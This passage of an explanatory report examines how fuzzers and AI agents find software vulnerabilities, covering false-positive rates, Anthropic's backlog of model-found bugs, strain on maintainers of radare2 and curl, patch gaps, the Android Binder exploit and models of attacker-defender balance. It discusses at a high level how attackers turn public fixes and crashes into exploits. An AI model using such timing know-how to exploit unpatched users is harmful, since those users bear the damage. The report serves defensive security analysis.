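Fuzzing can cost less than the amount in the first row. The smaller run described earlier triggered just as many vulnerabilities with one thirty-third of the computing time. If cost is proportional to computing time, that run cost about $100, or $12 per vulnerability, roughly the same as Gondar with GLM-5. Running Jazzer alone is still cheap for the bugs it can find quickly.

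### Findings that do not crash

Sheng and colleagues define a vulnerability as a place in the code where some input reliably causes a sanitizer error. This gives their system a clear test of success but excludes many of the bugs that agents now report. Anthropic's dashboard of vulnerabilities its models have found in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026) includes one in wolfSSL, an encryption library. Some encrypted messages carry a tag that shows whether anyone has altered them, and one of wolfSSL's functions decrypted such messages without checking the tag (CVE-2026-5479). The program accepted altered messages and carried on normally, so there was no error for a sanitizer to detect.

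An agent can support a report like this with a demonstration that anyone can reproduce, in this case an altered message that wolfSSL accepts. The demonstration is convincing because it is well known that an altered message should fail the check. With less familiar software, a person may have to read the documentation or ask the maintainers to find out whether the behavior is wrong.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes a direct test of this problem, in which researchers tried four ways of using a language model. Pogorelec (2026) reports the results in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. The test used 21 known logic bugs, most of them in SQLite and image-png, a library for reading and writing pictures. The model received only the source code in the "blind" version, while the "informed" version added the rule the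 code broke.

| Method | Found blind (of 21) | Found when given the rule (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
| The model tries to prove informally that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| The model guides symbolic execution, which analyzes a program's paths mathematically | 0 | 2 |
| The model assists a fuzzer | 0 | 1 |

These results are for Claude Mythos 5. The first two methods found nearly everything once they had the rule, so the main difficulty was working out what the program was supposed to do. The fuzzer found only one more bug with the rule, which suggests that writing down the missing rule is not always enough to make fuzzing effective.

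Newer models were better at working out the rule for themselves. Using code review in the blind version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five, Mythos 5 found 11 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The bugs became public between 2016 and 2026, so the models might have remembered them. To check, the researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it the code.

The scoring made the task easier than real bug hunting. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and an input succeeded if it gave different results in the faulty and repaired versions. The researchers assumed that a successful input meant the model had understood the broken rule, but with so many attempts the model could sometimes succeed without understanding it. More importantly, the check needs a repaired version, which nobody has for an undiscovered bug, so researchers can use it to measure models but not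 to confirm new findings. The researchers did find new bugs in a separate round, including some in macOS and the Rust compiler.

A mathematical proof can also provide an automatic check for new findings. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A proof covers every input that its assumptions allow, while fuzzing covers only the inputs tried. But a proof applies only to the property that someone wrote down, so proving that a program never reads outside its buffers would not show whether it accepts a forged certificate.

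### Second opinions from models and people

Where no automatic check exists, a second model can review the report. In the contest tests, Sheng and colleagues' system produced 1,030 distinct suspicions, and the reviewing agent judged 96 of them plausible. Those 96 included 35 of the 36 vulnerabilities that the system eventually confirmed. The agent wrongly rejected the other one, but a fuzzer later found it.

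Still, up to 61 of the 96 may have been wrong. Some of those 61 were probably duplicates or other real bugs, and the agent was told to let doubtful cases through because the sanitizer would test them later. Without a sanitizer, that policy would send maintainers many mistaken reports. A stricter reviewer would send fewer but might reject real bugs. A second model may also misunderstand the program in the same way as the first, especially if both are copies of the same model.

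Sheng's team checks the crashes a sanitizer detects before reporting them as bugs. In a later project, FuzzingBrain generated 472 harnesses for 58 libraries used in and around Chromium. The team first checks whether the harness used the library correctly, then reproduces the crash both through the harness and through the library's public functions. Finally, it compares the bug with what the maintainers say about which inputs they consider a threat. The team filed 30 bugs and discarded another 52 crashes, and it reports a false positive rate under 5 percent after these checks.

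Anthropic pays outside security firms to reproduce and assess its most important findings. In an early sample of 198 reports, the reviewers gave 89 percent the same severity rating as the model did, and Carlini and colleagues say that 98 percent of the ratings were within one level. These figures measure agreement about how serious the bugs were, not the share of reports that were correct.

According to the dashboard, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities by November 2, 2026. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 of those, or 94.2 percent, to be real.

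| Kind of check | Findings checked | Judged false |
|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer crashes reported to Firefox | 112 | 0 |
| Crashes that passed FuzzingBrain's further checks | 103 filed | under 5% |
| Anthropic's candidates, reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 5.8% |

The rates are closer than one might expect, but they measure different things. Firefox's developers confirmed the bugs in the first row. In the last row, the firms decided which bugs were real vulnerabilities, and a maintainer might disagree. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the firms' total includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because an attacker could not normally reach the code. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reported vulnerabilities after discovering that many were duplicates of its own findings.

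The 5.8 percent figure also combines memory errors, which a sanitizer can confirm, with logic bugs, which it cannot. If nearly all the memory errors were real, the false positive rate for the logic bugs must have been higher than 5.8 percent. One also cannot apply the rate to unreviewed candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to the ones that look most serious. With no errors in 112 Firefox reports, the true error rate for Firefox could still be as high as about 3 percent.

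The difference in effort is much larger than the difference in error rates. A sanitizer reports an error as soon as the program breaks a rule. In another bug-finding project, Anthropic sent its highest-priority candidates to three experts, who spent an average of an hour on each bug. The researchers dropped any bug that an expert doubted, then reviewed the rest themselves before contacting the maintainers.

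## Triage, repair and the delay before users are protected

Confirming a bug, whether with a sanitizer or an hour of an expert's time, does not protect users. The maintainers still have to fix it and release a new version. Many people get that version through another product, such as a Linux distribution or a phone, whose maker has to adopt the fix. Users then have to install the update.

| Step | Who does it | What OSS-Fuzz automated |
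|---|---|---|
| Triage: sorting reports into real, duplicate, harmless and urgent | Maintainers | Removing duplicates, repeating the crash, dating the bug, guessing its severity |
| Repair | Maintainers | Testing the fix |
| Release | Maintainers | Nothing |
| Adoption | Linux distributions, phone makers and others that build on the software | Nothing |
| Installation | Users and administrators | Nothing |

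### How long repairs take

OSS-Fuzz's reports record when a bug entered the code, when the fuzzer found it and when the crash stopped. Ding and Le Goues used these dates to track 23,907 bugs in 316 projects between May 2016 and October 2020. The median bug took 5 days to detect and another 5.3 days to fix. Of the bugs that developers fixed, 90 percent were fixed within the 90 days before a report becomes public.

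Those figures leave out the bugs that nobody fixed. When the researchers collected their data, 5,148 bugs, or 22 percent, were still open, and the median open bug had been open for 437 days. When these are counted, developers fixed about 71 percent of all bugs within 90 days. The detection time also understates how long bugs went unnoticed, because it starts from the earliest build in which ClusterFuzz finds the crash, and ClusterFuzz has no builds from before a project joined. That may partly explain why Keller and colleagues, cited earlier, found that the median OSS-Fuzz bug had been in the code for 324 days before it was fixed.

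| Kind of bug | Median days to fix |
|---|---|
| Memory leak | 2.3 |
| Buffer overflow write | 2.8 |
| All fixed bugs | 5.3 |
| Timeout | 10 |
| Fuzz blocker | 12 |
| Flaky bug | 43 |

Developers quickly fixed overflow writes, which are dangerous. They were even quicker to fix memory leaks, which are much less dangerous but may be easier to repair. They took longer than average to fix fuzz blockers, even though these keep the fuzzer from finding other bugs. Apart from flaky crashes, the bugs most likely to stay open were timeouts and out-of-memory errors, with 21 percent of each unfixed. Ding and Le Goues suggest that these do less harm and are tedious to reproduce.

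### Thousands of bugs, 98 identifiers

A fix in the source code only helps other products if their makers know they need it. Many learn this from CVE identifiers, which a public list assigns to known vulnerabilities (for example, CVE-2023-4863). Ding and Le Goues found CVE identifiers for only 98 OSS-Fuzz bugs. Even among the 438 buffer overflow writes, only 40 had one. The true number is probably somewhat higher, since the researchers could only count CVE records that linked to an OSS-Fuzz report.

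Alex Gaynor, who had helped several projects join OSS-Fuzz, counted nearly 3,000 bugs that it had classed as security problems in *Thousands of vulnerabilities, almost no CVEs* (2019), a post to the oss-security mailing list. Few had CVE identifiers, which Linux distributions use to decide which fixes to copy into the older versions they still support. Gaynor gave three likely reasons: identifiers are a nuisance to obtain, nobody is seeking credit for a bug found by a fuzzer, and there were too many bugs. He picked one ImageMagick bug at random and found that it could still be triggered on a supported version of Ubuntu. More than 100 other bugs were public and had no fix.

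Nine days later, Gaynor wrote that programmers could not keep producing vulnerabilities at this rate and "clean up afterwards by finding them with fuzzing", because at some point the number becomes overwhelming. He wanted programmers to create fewer vulnerabilities in the first place, for instance by using programming languages that prevent memory errors.

Some people who replied questioned how dangerous the bugs were. Friesenhahn (2019), who maintains the image software GraphicsMagick, wrote in the same thread that many or most of the reports he had dealt with didn't matter for security. Some concerned tiny over-reads that stayed within memory the program already had, and others concerned slow code that looked alarming only because sanitizers slowed it further. When he asked where Gaynor had got his suggestion that 20 percent of the bugs might be exploitable, Gaynor replied that he had made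 the number up.

Böck (2019), who had rediscovered Heartbleed with AFL, agreed that distributions lacked the staff to copy every security fix and thought they should admit it. But he considered fuzzing a net benefit and expected the number of remaining bugs to decline steeply. Simon McVittie of Debian warned against assigning CVE identifiers freely, because if most CVEs turned out to be harmless, people would learn to ignore them and miss the ones that mattered.

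Nobody in the thread had data on exploitability, so that part of the argument remained unresolved. Later evidence on the supply of bugs favors Gaynor. OSS-Fuzz kept finding new bugs in established projects at a steady rate, mostly because developers kept introducing them. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) concludes that missing or late CVE identifiers still leave dependent projects without prompt notice of updates they need.

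### A fix that never reached the phones

Three months after Gaynor's messages, a case came to light in which attackers had benefited from such a gap. It began with syzbot, Google's system for continuously running the kernel fuzzer syzkaller. Unlike OSS-Fuzz, syzbot sends most new crashes straight to public mailing lists and shows them on a public website, so attackers can read about a crash as soon as the developers can.

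Kernel developers have never caught up with syzbot's reports, and hundreds of Linux crashes have been open on its website at a time. Ding and Le Goues cite a study of 2,269 syzbot bugs in four operating systems. Among bugs that developers fixed, the median repair took 38 days in Linux and less than 20 in the others, compared with about five days for OSS-Fuzz's bugs.

In November 2017, syzbot reported a use of freed memory in Binder, the part of the Linux kernel that Android apps and system services use to exchange messages. A program could have the kernel monitor a Binder connection for activity. If the program then closed its side in a certain way, the kernel freed the record of the connection while the monitoring code still held a pointer into that record. An attacker who could already run code on a phone, for example through a malicious app, could exploit the bug to take full control of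 it.

Linux developers fixed the bug in February 2018, and the fix also went into several of the kernel versions Google maintains for Android. But the bug had no CVE, and Google did not list it in Android's monthly security bulletins, which phone makers use to decide what to patch. Many phones already on sale never received the fix, including Google's own Pixel 2 and models from Samsung, Huawei and Xiaomi.

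In September 2019, Google's Project Zero team learned that someone was using an exploit for the bug against phones. It told the Android team and, because of the attacks, gave them seven days before publication instead of the usual 90. Project Zero published its findings in early October. The bug received the identifier CVE-2019-2215 only then, and Google put the fix in that month's Android update.

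The automated steps had all worked almost two years earlier, when the fuzzer found the input and a kernel sanitizer caught the error. Developers repaired it within about three months, but phones remained open to attack for another 20 months because nobody told the phone makers that this change, one of thousands made to Linux, was a security fix. Giving the bug an identifier in 2018 might not have protected every phone, since some makers are slow even with fixes they know about, but it would have put the bug into the process they follow for security fixes.

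### Anthropic's queue

Agents have made bugs easier to find, but they have not added maintainers. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company's models had produced more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software by October 2026, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. The November 2 dashboard shows almost 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews.

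The figures for May come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its program to give selected companies early access to Mythos Preview, and from a report by The Hacker News (2026).

| Stage | May 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspicion that a model produced, before anyone checked it. Between May and November, reviewers confirmed roughly 800 findings a month. At that pace, they would need about three years for the 31,590 candidates still waiting, even if the models produced no more.

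Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to maintainers by November. Outside firms had checked 1,862 of them, and Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 directly, without that check. Comparing the 1,862 with the 6,009 confirmed findings suggests that as many as 4,100 real bugs had not yet reached the maintainers. The actual number is lower, because the 6,009 include duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports, and Anthropic knew of fixes for 629 bugs, about 12 percent of those reported, counting a bug as fixed whether or not users had installed the fix.

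By May, developers had fixed 75 of the 530 most serious bugs Anthropic had reported. Anthropic explained that the 90-day period had barely begun and that some fixes appear without any announcement. It also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. The 90-day explanation is weaker now, because every report from May is well past that limit. However, many of the 5,087 are more recent, and the dashboard does not break down the fixes by age. Anthropic also estimated that a serious bug took two weeks to fix, but if that estimate covers only the bugs that already had a fix in May, it describes the quickest cases.

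### Counts from other programs

GitHub and Microsoft tried sending fewer reports. In a pilot with six open-source projects, they reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). A Microsoft model did the first scan, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers checked what remained and worked out a fix for each bug. The manual checks took about two days per project, according to a Taiwanese news report (商傳媒, 2026, *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗*). By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 bugs, but only 14 of the fixes were in a released version.

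The security company Trail of Bits publishes a running count of the bugs it has reported in 70 codebases. It lists 2,036 potential bugs, 1,357 as "reported + confirmed", 213 with a proposed fix awaiting the project's approval, and 466 with a fix that the project has merged. The last three numbers add up to 2,036, so the 1,357 probably include every report without a proposed or merged fix, not just those that proved correct. The total also includes reports that were closed during triage.

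| Source | Reports | Fixed | What the reports include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,087 | 629 (12%) | 3,225 that no outside firm checked |
| Trail of Bits | 2,036 | 466 (23%) | Reports closed during triage |
| GitHub and Microsoft | 99 | 55 (56%) | Only bugs that researchers had checked, each with a suggested fix |
| radare2 | 372 | about 200 (54%) | Unreviewed reports to a single project |

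The percentages are not directly comparable, because the reports differ in age and severity and the programs chose their projects differently. The high rate in GitHub's pilot fits its organizers' view that maintainers need checked reports with fixes attached. But the six projects worked closely with the organizers, so they may also have given the reports more attention than usual.

### Two projects on the receiving end

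The maintainer of radare2, a toolkit for analyzing compiled programs, works on it as a hobby and writes under the name pancake. In October 2026 he signed up for OSS Scanner, the Anthropic service that sends findings without human review. Two weeks later, at one in the morning, he received 372 reports. In *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), he says he found no false positives among them, even though he had fuzzed the code for years and already fixed bugs an OpenAI system found earlier that year.

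His project's policy was to fix and publish any known vulnerability within 24 hours. Meeting that deadline was clearly impossible, so his employer gave him two weeks of paid time, and with the help of several language models he fixed about 200 bugs in four days. Investigating the reports then turned up similar mistakes elsewhere, and the list grew to about 1,500 entries, including duplicates and problems that would require a redesign. He notes that Firefox, with more than 100 developers, took about two months to fix 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview.

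Curl has a small security team, and its reports were less clear-cut. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the project was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2026, *26th May 2026*). The quality was higher than ever, which added to the workload because a good report takes longer to assess than an obviously bad one (Stenberg, 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*). Deciding whether a report describes a vulnerability takes between hours and days, while the fix is usually quick.

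The curl release at the start of September contained ten vulnerability announcements and more than 300 bug fixes. Shortly before it, the team had to stop assessing new reports for a while, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*. The next release, originally planned for October 14, addressed another 22 vulnerabilities. One was so serious that the team brought the release forward by a few weeks, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

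OSS Scanner also sent curl 45 reports of vulnerabilities. The team accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, since its suggested fix would have introduced the flaw it described. Stenberg thought the reports were good but far too often labelled bugs as vulnerabilities.

Professional testers had rated an early version of the scanner much more highly. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that they examined 97 findings and judged 85 fit to send to maintainers, 11 duplicates and one invalid. They looked only at findings rated high or critical, and curl is unusually well tested, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. Still, a report can be accurate about the code and wrong about whether the bug matters, and maintainers are best placed to judge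 whether it matters. Anthropic recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with their verified reports, and acknowledges that many do not.

Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security of what this work costs. Scanning a program of 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times the cost of the scan. Contrast Security sells security products, and a team would probably skip some of the minor findings, but even a tenth of that review would cost far more than the scan.

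### Patches written by models

Language models can also write fixes, and testing a fix is partly automatic. The maintainer can rerun the input that caused the crash, then run the project's other tests to see whether anything else broke. But a patch can stop the crash without fixing the mistake. Suppose a report about the `echo` function comes with an input that sets `n` to 20. A patch that rejects any value of 20 or more stops that crash, but an `n` of 11 still makes the function read past the end of its array.

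According to pancake, the patches that Anthropic sent to radare2 often treated the symptom instead of the cause, overlooked design decisions and left similar bugs in nearby code. He reworked many of the patches, which required knowing how the code was supposed to behave.

Automatic patching works better when the people who find the bug also own the code. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanning tool. Anthropic attributes the difference from its open-source work largely to these companies repairing their own software instead of waiting for volunteers. The total doesn't show how many of the patches removed the underlying mistake.

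So far, model-written patches speed up one step, writing the fix. They helped pancake, who could hardly have fixed 50 bugs a day by hand. They would help curl less, because Stenberg's team spends most of its time assessing reports. Even a perfect patch needs a maintainer who trusts it enough to merge it. In GitHub's pilot, most of the finished fixes were still waiting for a release.

### The patch gap

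The time between a fix appearing in source code and its reaching users is called the patch gap. For open-source software it is a dangerous period, because anyone can read the fix. The repair to `echo` is one added line:

```c
if (n > 10) return;
```

An attacker can learn from this line which function has the bug and which values trigger it, while everyone who has not yet updated is still running the old code. OSS-Fuzz later makes an attack easier by publishing its report, which includes the input that causes the crash. According to Ding and Le Goues, it does so 30 days after the fix, or 90 days after the discovery if that comes first. Anthropic follows the software industry's usual practice of publishing details about 45 days after a patch.

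Such waiting periods protect users only if users update before attackers have a working exploit. Suppose a phone receives a fix 45 days after it appears in the source code. If an attacker needs 40 days to turn the fix into an exploit, the phone is exposed for five days. If an AI agent does the same work in one day, the phone is exposed for 44 days, even though the phone maker is no slower than before.

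On CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can trigger a known bug from a description, Anthropic now puts the best success rate at over 85 percent. A fix often reveals at least as much as a written description, so agents should be able to trigger most memory-safety bugs soon after the fix becomes public, though an attacker would still have to turn the crash into an exploit.

In practice, patch gaps are often much longer than 45 days. In the 2019 discussion, Friesenhahn estimated that most users would get a fixed version of an open-source program within four years. Android phones received the Binder fix 20 months after it became public. Such delays were already too long when people had to write every exploit by hand.

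Curl's early October release is one way to shorten the delay. Stenberg says the project now also handles low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public from the start. This lets outsiders help assess them but gives attackers the same information before there is a fix.

Installing updates faster has its own risks. McVittie recalled a 2014 fix for a minor vulnerability in D-Bus, which Linux programs use to communicate. The vulnerability let a user of a machine disrupt service on it, but the fix kept some machines from starting reliably and so affected more people than the vulnerability did. Administrators test updates first to avoid this kind of failure, and the testing time is part of the patch gap.

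## Whether attackers or defenders gain

Anyone can download AFL, and it finds the same bugs for an attacker as for a maintainer. A maintainer can fix a bug for everyone who installs the update, but an attacker can exploit it against anyone who hasn't.

### What each side brings to fuzzing

Defenders have the source code, so they can compile a program with coverage instrumentation and sanitizers. Attackers can do the same with open-source software, but for most commercial products they have only the compiled program, which makes fuzzing slower and buffer over-reads harder to catch. Defenders can also fuzz a change before release. If OSS-Fuzz catches a new bug within hours, most users never run the faulty code.

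However, attackers may need only one good bug. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla cites Anderson's theoretical argument that having many hard-to-find vulnerabilities favors the attacker, because finding one is easier than finding them all.

Attackers can also succeed with less work than defenders. In the Security Cryptography Whatever interview with Zalewski, a host who works on Chrome said that an engineering team needs a fuzzer it can run on every change, so that old bugs don't come back. A company that sells exploits could run one for a few months, use the backlog of bugs it found, and run it again later. He was guessing, since he has never worked for such a company.

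Attackers can skip fuzzing by using crashes that others have published. The vulnerability researcher Thomas Ptacek said his company, which runs virtual machines for customers, was concerned that its servers were repairing file systems whose contents the customers controlled. To see how serious this was, an engineer looked through the public crashes from syzkaller, the kernel fuzzer, and could reproduce some of them right away. Nobody had established whether they were exploitable.

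### Rescorla's condition

In 2005, Eric Rescorla questioned whether finding vulnerabilities does any good. He considers someone who is the first to discover a vulnerability in widely used software and can either report it or keep quiet. A report leads to a fix, but attackers also learn about the bug from the fix and break into machines that haven't been updated. Rescorla calls the damage from these break-ins C_pub, for public exploitation. If the finder keeps quiet, an attacker may discover the bug and use it secretly for a while, causing damage he calls C_priv. Eventually someone notices, a fix comes out, and the public exploitation follows anyway.

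| | Attackers never find the bug | Attackers find the bug |
|---|---|---|
| The finder reports it | C_pub | C_pub |
| The finder keeps quiet | 0 | C_priv + C_pub |

If p is the chance that attackers find the bug, reporting it lowers the expected cost only when

```
p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub
```

Suppose public exploitation would cost $10 million and secret exploitation another $5 million. If p is the probability of incurring both costs after keeping quiet, then keeping quiet has an expected cost of p times $15 million. Reporting would cost $10 million, so it helps only if p is above two-thirds.

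Rescorla thought p was probably much lower. He assumed that people find vulnerabilities in no particular order, so if a program has many, two searchers will seldom find the same one. His data were consistent with people finding vulnerabilities at a constant rate for years, as they would if the supply were practically unlimited. He also tried to make assumptions that favored disclosure, such as that only attackers rediscover bugs.

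Fuzzing weakens this argument in two ways. First, the model covers only software that people already use. If a fuzzer finds a bug before release, C_pub is close to zero, because there are no outdated machines to attack. About 77 percent of the new bugs in OSS-Fuzz came from recent code changes, and many of those fixes would have come before release. Second, the model's assumption about the order in which people find bugs fails for easy ones. If one input in 10,000 triggers a bug, every competent fuzzer that reaches the code will find it, so p is close to 1. Rescorla notes that if people always found vulnerabilities in the same order, someone else would soon find one that a researcher had kept secret.

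His argument is stronger for old, hard-to-find bugs in software that users update slowly. Linux developers fixed the Binder bug 20 months before Android phones got the fix, and anyone could read the fix in the meantime.

### How often two people find the same bug

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND report, Ablon and Bogart used real exploits to estimate the rate of rediscovery. They studied a private collection of more than 200 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016, about 40 percent of which were still unknown to the public, according to Federal Times. A vulnerability lasted 6.9 years on average before it became public. After one year, outsiders had found about 5.7 percent of a given stockpile. The risk of rediscovery in the first ninety days was below 1 percent, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*.

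*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated that two parties independently find 15 to 20 percent of vulnerabilities within a year, a much higher figure than RAND's. It studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly in browsers and Android, and counted duplicate reports for software that many people were searching at once, often with fuzzers. RAND's collection came from people who were keeping their finds secret and had reason to choose bugs that others would miss.

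Both studies have gaps. Lawfare notes that RAND's collection is small and may be unusual. RAND also measures how often a vulnerability became public, whereas critics of government secrecy worry about foreign intelligence services finding the same vulnerabilities and keeping them secret. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, says that in his experience a zero-day lasts about one year on average and three at most.

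With Rescorla's formula, each estimate implies how costly secret exploitation would have to be for reporting to pay off:

| Chance that attackers find the bug | Secret exploitation must cost more than |
|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND, one year) | 16.5 times public exploitation |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 5.7 times |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 4 times |
| 60% | 0.7 times |

The first three rows overstate the requirement, because an unreported bug can stay in the code for many years, and the chance that someone finds it keeps growing. The last row uses Groß's estimate that Fuzzilli and Big Sleep could both have found about 60 percent of recent V8 vulnerabilities. Both tools belong to Google, so the estimate doesn't measure attackers, but it suggests that rediscovery becomes much more common when everyone searches the same code with good tools, which makes finding and fixing bugs more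 worthwhile.

### What happens as both sides search harder

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modeled what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They suggest that extra investment in finding software vulnerabilities helps attackers when both sides invest little and defenders when both invest a lot.

Suppose a program has ten exploitable bugs, and each side has the same chance of finding any one of them. The defender fixes every bug it finds, and the attacker succeeds if it finds at least one that hasn't been fixed.

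| Chance that each side finds a given bug | Attacker succeeds if users install every fix | Attacker succeeds if users never update |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 10% |
| 10% | 61% | 65% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 61% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 9% | almost 100% |

In the second column, the attacker gains at first because the two sides mostly find different bugs. Later the defender finds nearly every bug the attacker finds, so the attacker's chances fall again. In the third column, the attacker's chances never fall because nobody installs the fixes.

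Real software may never reach the state shown at the bottom of the table. Each additional bug takes exponentially more fuzzing to find, so the rarest ones stay hidden for a long time, and programmers keep adding new ones. The calculation also uses equal resources for attackers and defenders. In practice, Google runs fuzzers on its own browser at a scale few attackers could match, while a volunteer project may have less computing power than its attackers.

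Fuzzers eventually stop finding new bugs, which helps defenders. Lohn and Jackson argue that a fast method that soon stops finding bugs is well suited to testing before release, because it leaves little for attackers who use the same method later. A more creative method that never stops finding bugs could be counterproductive, they argue, by "continually flooding the market with vulnerabilities" that someone then has to fix.

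They also modeled the race between patches and exploits. They estimated from earlier studies that half of the affected machines install a patch within about 100 days. They concluded that automatic exploit writing helps attackers more than automatic patch writing helps defenders, but that installing patches faster could matter more than either.

Their patching curve can be used to estimate how faster exploits and faster updates would change exposure. RAND found that the median exploit took 22 days to write. If attackers have an exploit 22 days after a fix comes out, the average machine is exposed for about 124 days. If they have one after a single day, exposure rises to 143 days, but it would drop to 71 if machines also updated twice as fast. Most of the exposure comes from machines that take months to update, which are in danger even if attackers are slow. However, the calculation covers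 only one vulnerability that attackers have already chosen to exploit. If exploits become easier to write, attackers may write them for many vulnerabilities they would once have ignored.

### Exploited zero-days

If fuzzing had mainly helped attackers, one might expect their use of zero-days to keep rising. Google's threat intelligence team counts the zero-days exploited before a patch was available. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026) reports 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025. The yearly total had stayed between 60 and 100 for several years, though it was higher than before 2021.

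These are small numbers next to the more than 13,000 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz alone had found by May 2025. Attackers evidently did not use most of the bugs that a fuzzer could have found. Many of those bugs were probably useless for an attack, and attackers may have had all the zero-days they needed.

The targets changed more than the total did. Browsers, which companies fuzz heavily, accounted for less than 10 percent of the 2025 zero-days, a far smaller share than in 2021 and 2022. Business software and equipment accounted for a record 48 percent, or 43 zero-days. Of those, 21 were in security and networking products, and they often arose because the product didn't properly check its input or a user's permissions. Memory errors accounted for only about 35 percent of all zero-days.

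The decline in browser attacks is the best sign in these figures that defenders have gained. Charrier and colleagues attribute it to better-protected browsers but add that attackers have become more careful, so researchers may be missing more attacks. Browser makers also added sandboxes, which confine a program so that taking it over does less damage, along with automatic updates and other protections. In the podcast, Zalewski gave most of the credit to measures that make a bug hard to exploit reliably, because attackers may then need to combine five or ten bugs.

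Attackers' known use of fuzzers provides even less evidence. The Australian survey dates it to around 2000 but counts public security research as attackers' work. Carlini and colleagues say that large-scale fuzzing did help attackers find vulnerabilities faster, but give no figures. People who sell exploits have no reason to publish how they found a bug, and usually nobody can tell from the exploit.

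### Safer languages

A different approach is to write new code in languages that prevent most memory errors, such as Rust. As Google did more of this in Android, memory-safety bugs fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, Google engineers Vander Stoep and Rebert reported in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024).

Memory-safety bugs are concentrated in new code, because people find and fix the ones in old code over time. Once new code stops adding them, the total falls, so Google did not have to rewrite all the old code. Gaynor asked for this remedy in 2019.

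Fuzzing is still useful as one way to clear bugs out of old code, and Google kept fuzzing Android throughout. But Android also had fuzzers before 2019, so the shift in languages better explains the steep drop. This suggests that preventing a type of bug can be more effective than searching for it.

No study has isolated fuzzing's effect on the balance between attackers and defenders. Ideally, researchers would randomly choose which of a set of similar projects to fuzz, then compare how often attackers exploited each group. OSS-Fuzz instead accepts important projects, which attackers and auditors also study most. Fuzzing also spread during the same years as sandboxes, bug bounties and safer languages, which makes their effects hard to separate. Even a randomized trial would have too few attacks to compare, because attackers used no more than 100 known zero-days across all software in any year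 through 2025. Researchers also can't count the attacks that fuzzing prevented.

### Four forecasts for agents

Carlini and colleagues write that fuzzers helped attackers, as people had feared, but that AFL and OSS-Fuzz are now important parts of defense. They expect language models to follow the same course after a transition that "may be tumultuous." They think defenders will, in the long run, direct their resources more efficiently and fix bugs before new code ships. Google Cloud's deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, similarly forecasts a risky period followed by code that is harder to exploit.

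The argument that defenders gain in the long run is most convincing for companies that control both the code and its updates. They can scan a program before attackers see it, and one fix can reach every customer. The historical evidence is weaker, because browser attacks declined but no one has shown that fuzzing caused the decline. Anthropic also sells the models whose long-term effects it is predicting.

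Ptacek sees fuzzing as a less reassuring precedent. He says it produced a surge of bugs, but discoveries then settled at a new baseline and vulnerability research looked much as it had before. He expects agents to differ because they understand code and can write working exploits, while fuzzers mostly produce large numbers of unanalyzed crashes.

Ptacek (2026), *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, argues that routers, printers and hospital systems were protected partly because experts weren't interested in them. The few people who can write advanced exploits concentrate on valuable targets such as browsers and iPhones. AI agents don't favor particular targets, so attackers can use them against everything. Ptacek worries less about Chrome, iOS and Android, which have expert staff and update themselves, than about devices that someone has to visit and update by hand.

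Zalewski agrees that the technology is impressive but thinks his field exaggerates the importance of vulnerabilities. He argues that discovery is symmetric, because any tool an attacker can use is also available to the defender. If zero-days in Chrome become easier to find, Google can search harder and restore the earlier balance. He also says companies generally got hacked because of more basic problems than zero-days, such as not knowing what machines they owned, not installing updates, and employees who fell for fake emails. In his view, Bitcoin changed company security more than any hacking technique did, because it gave ransomware gangs a way to collect large payments.

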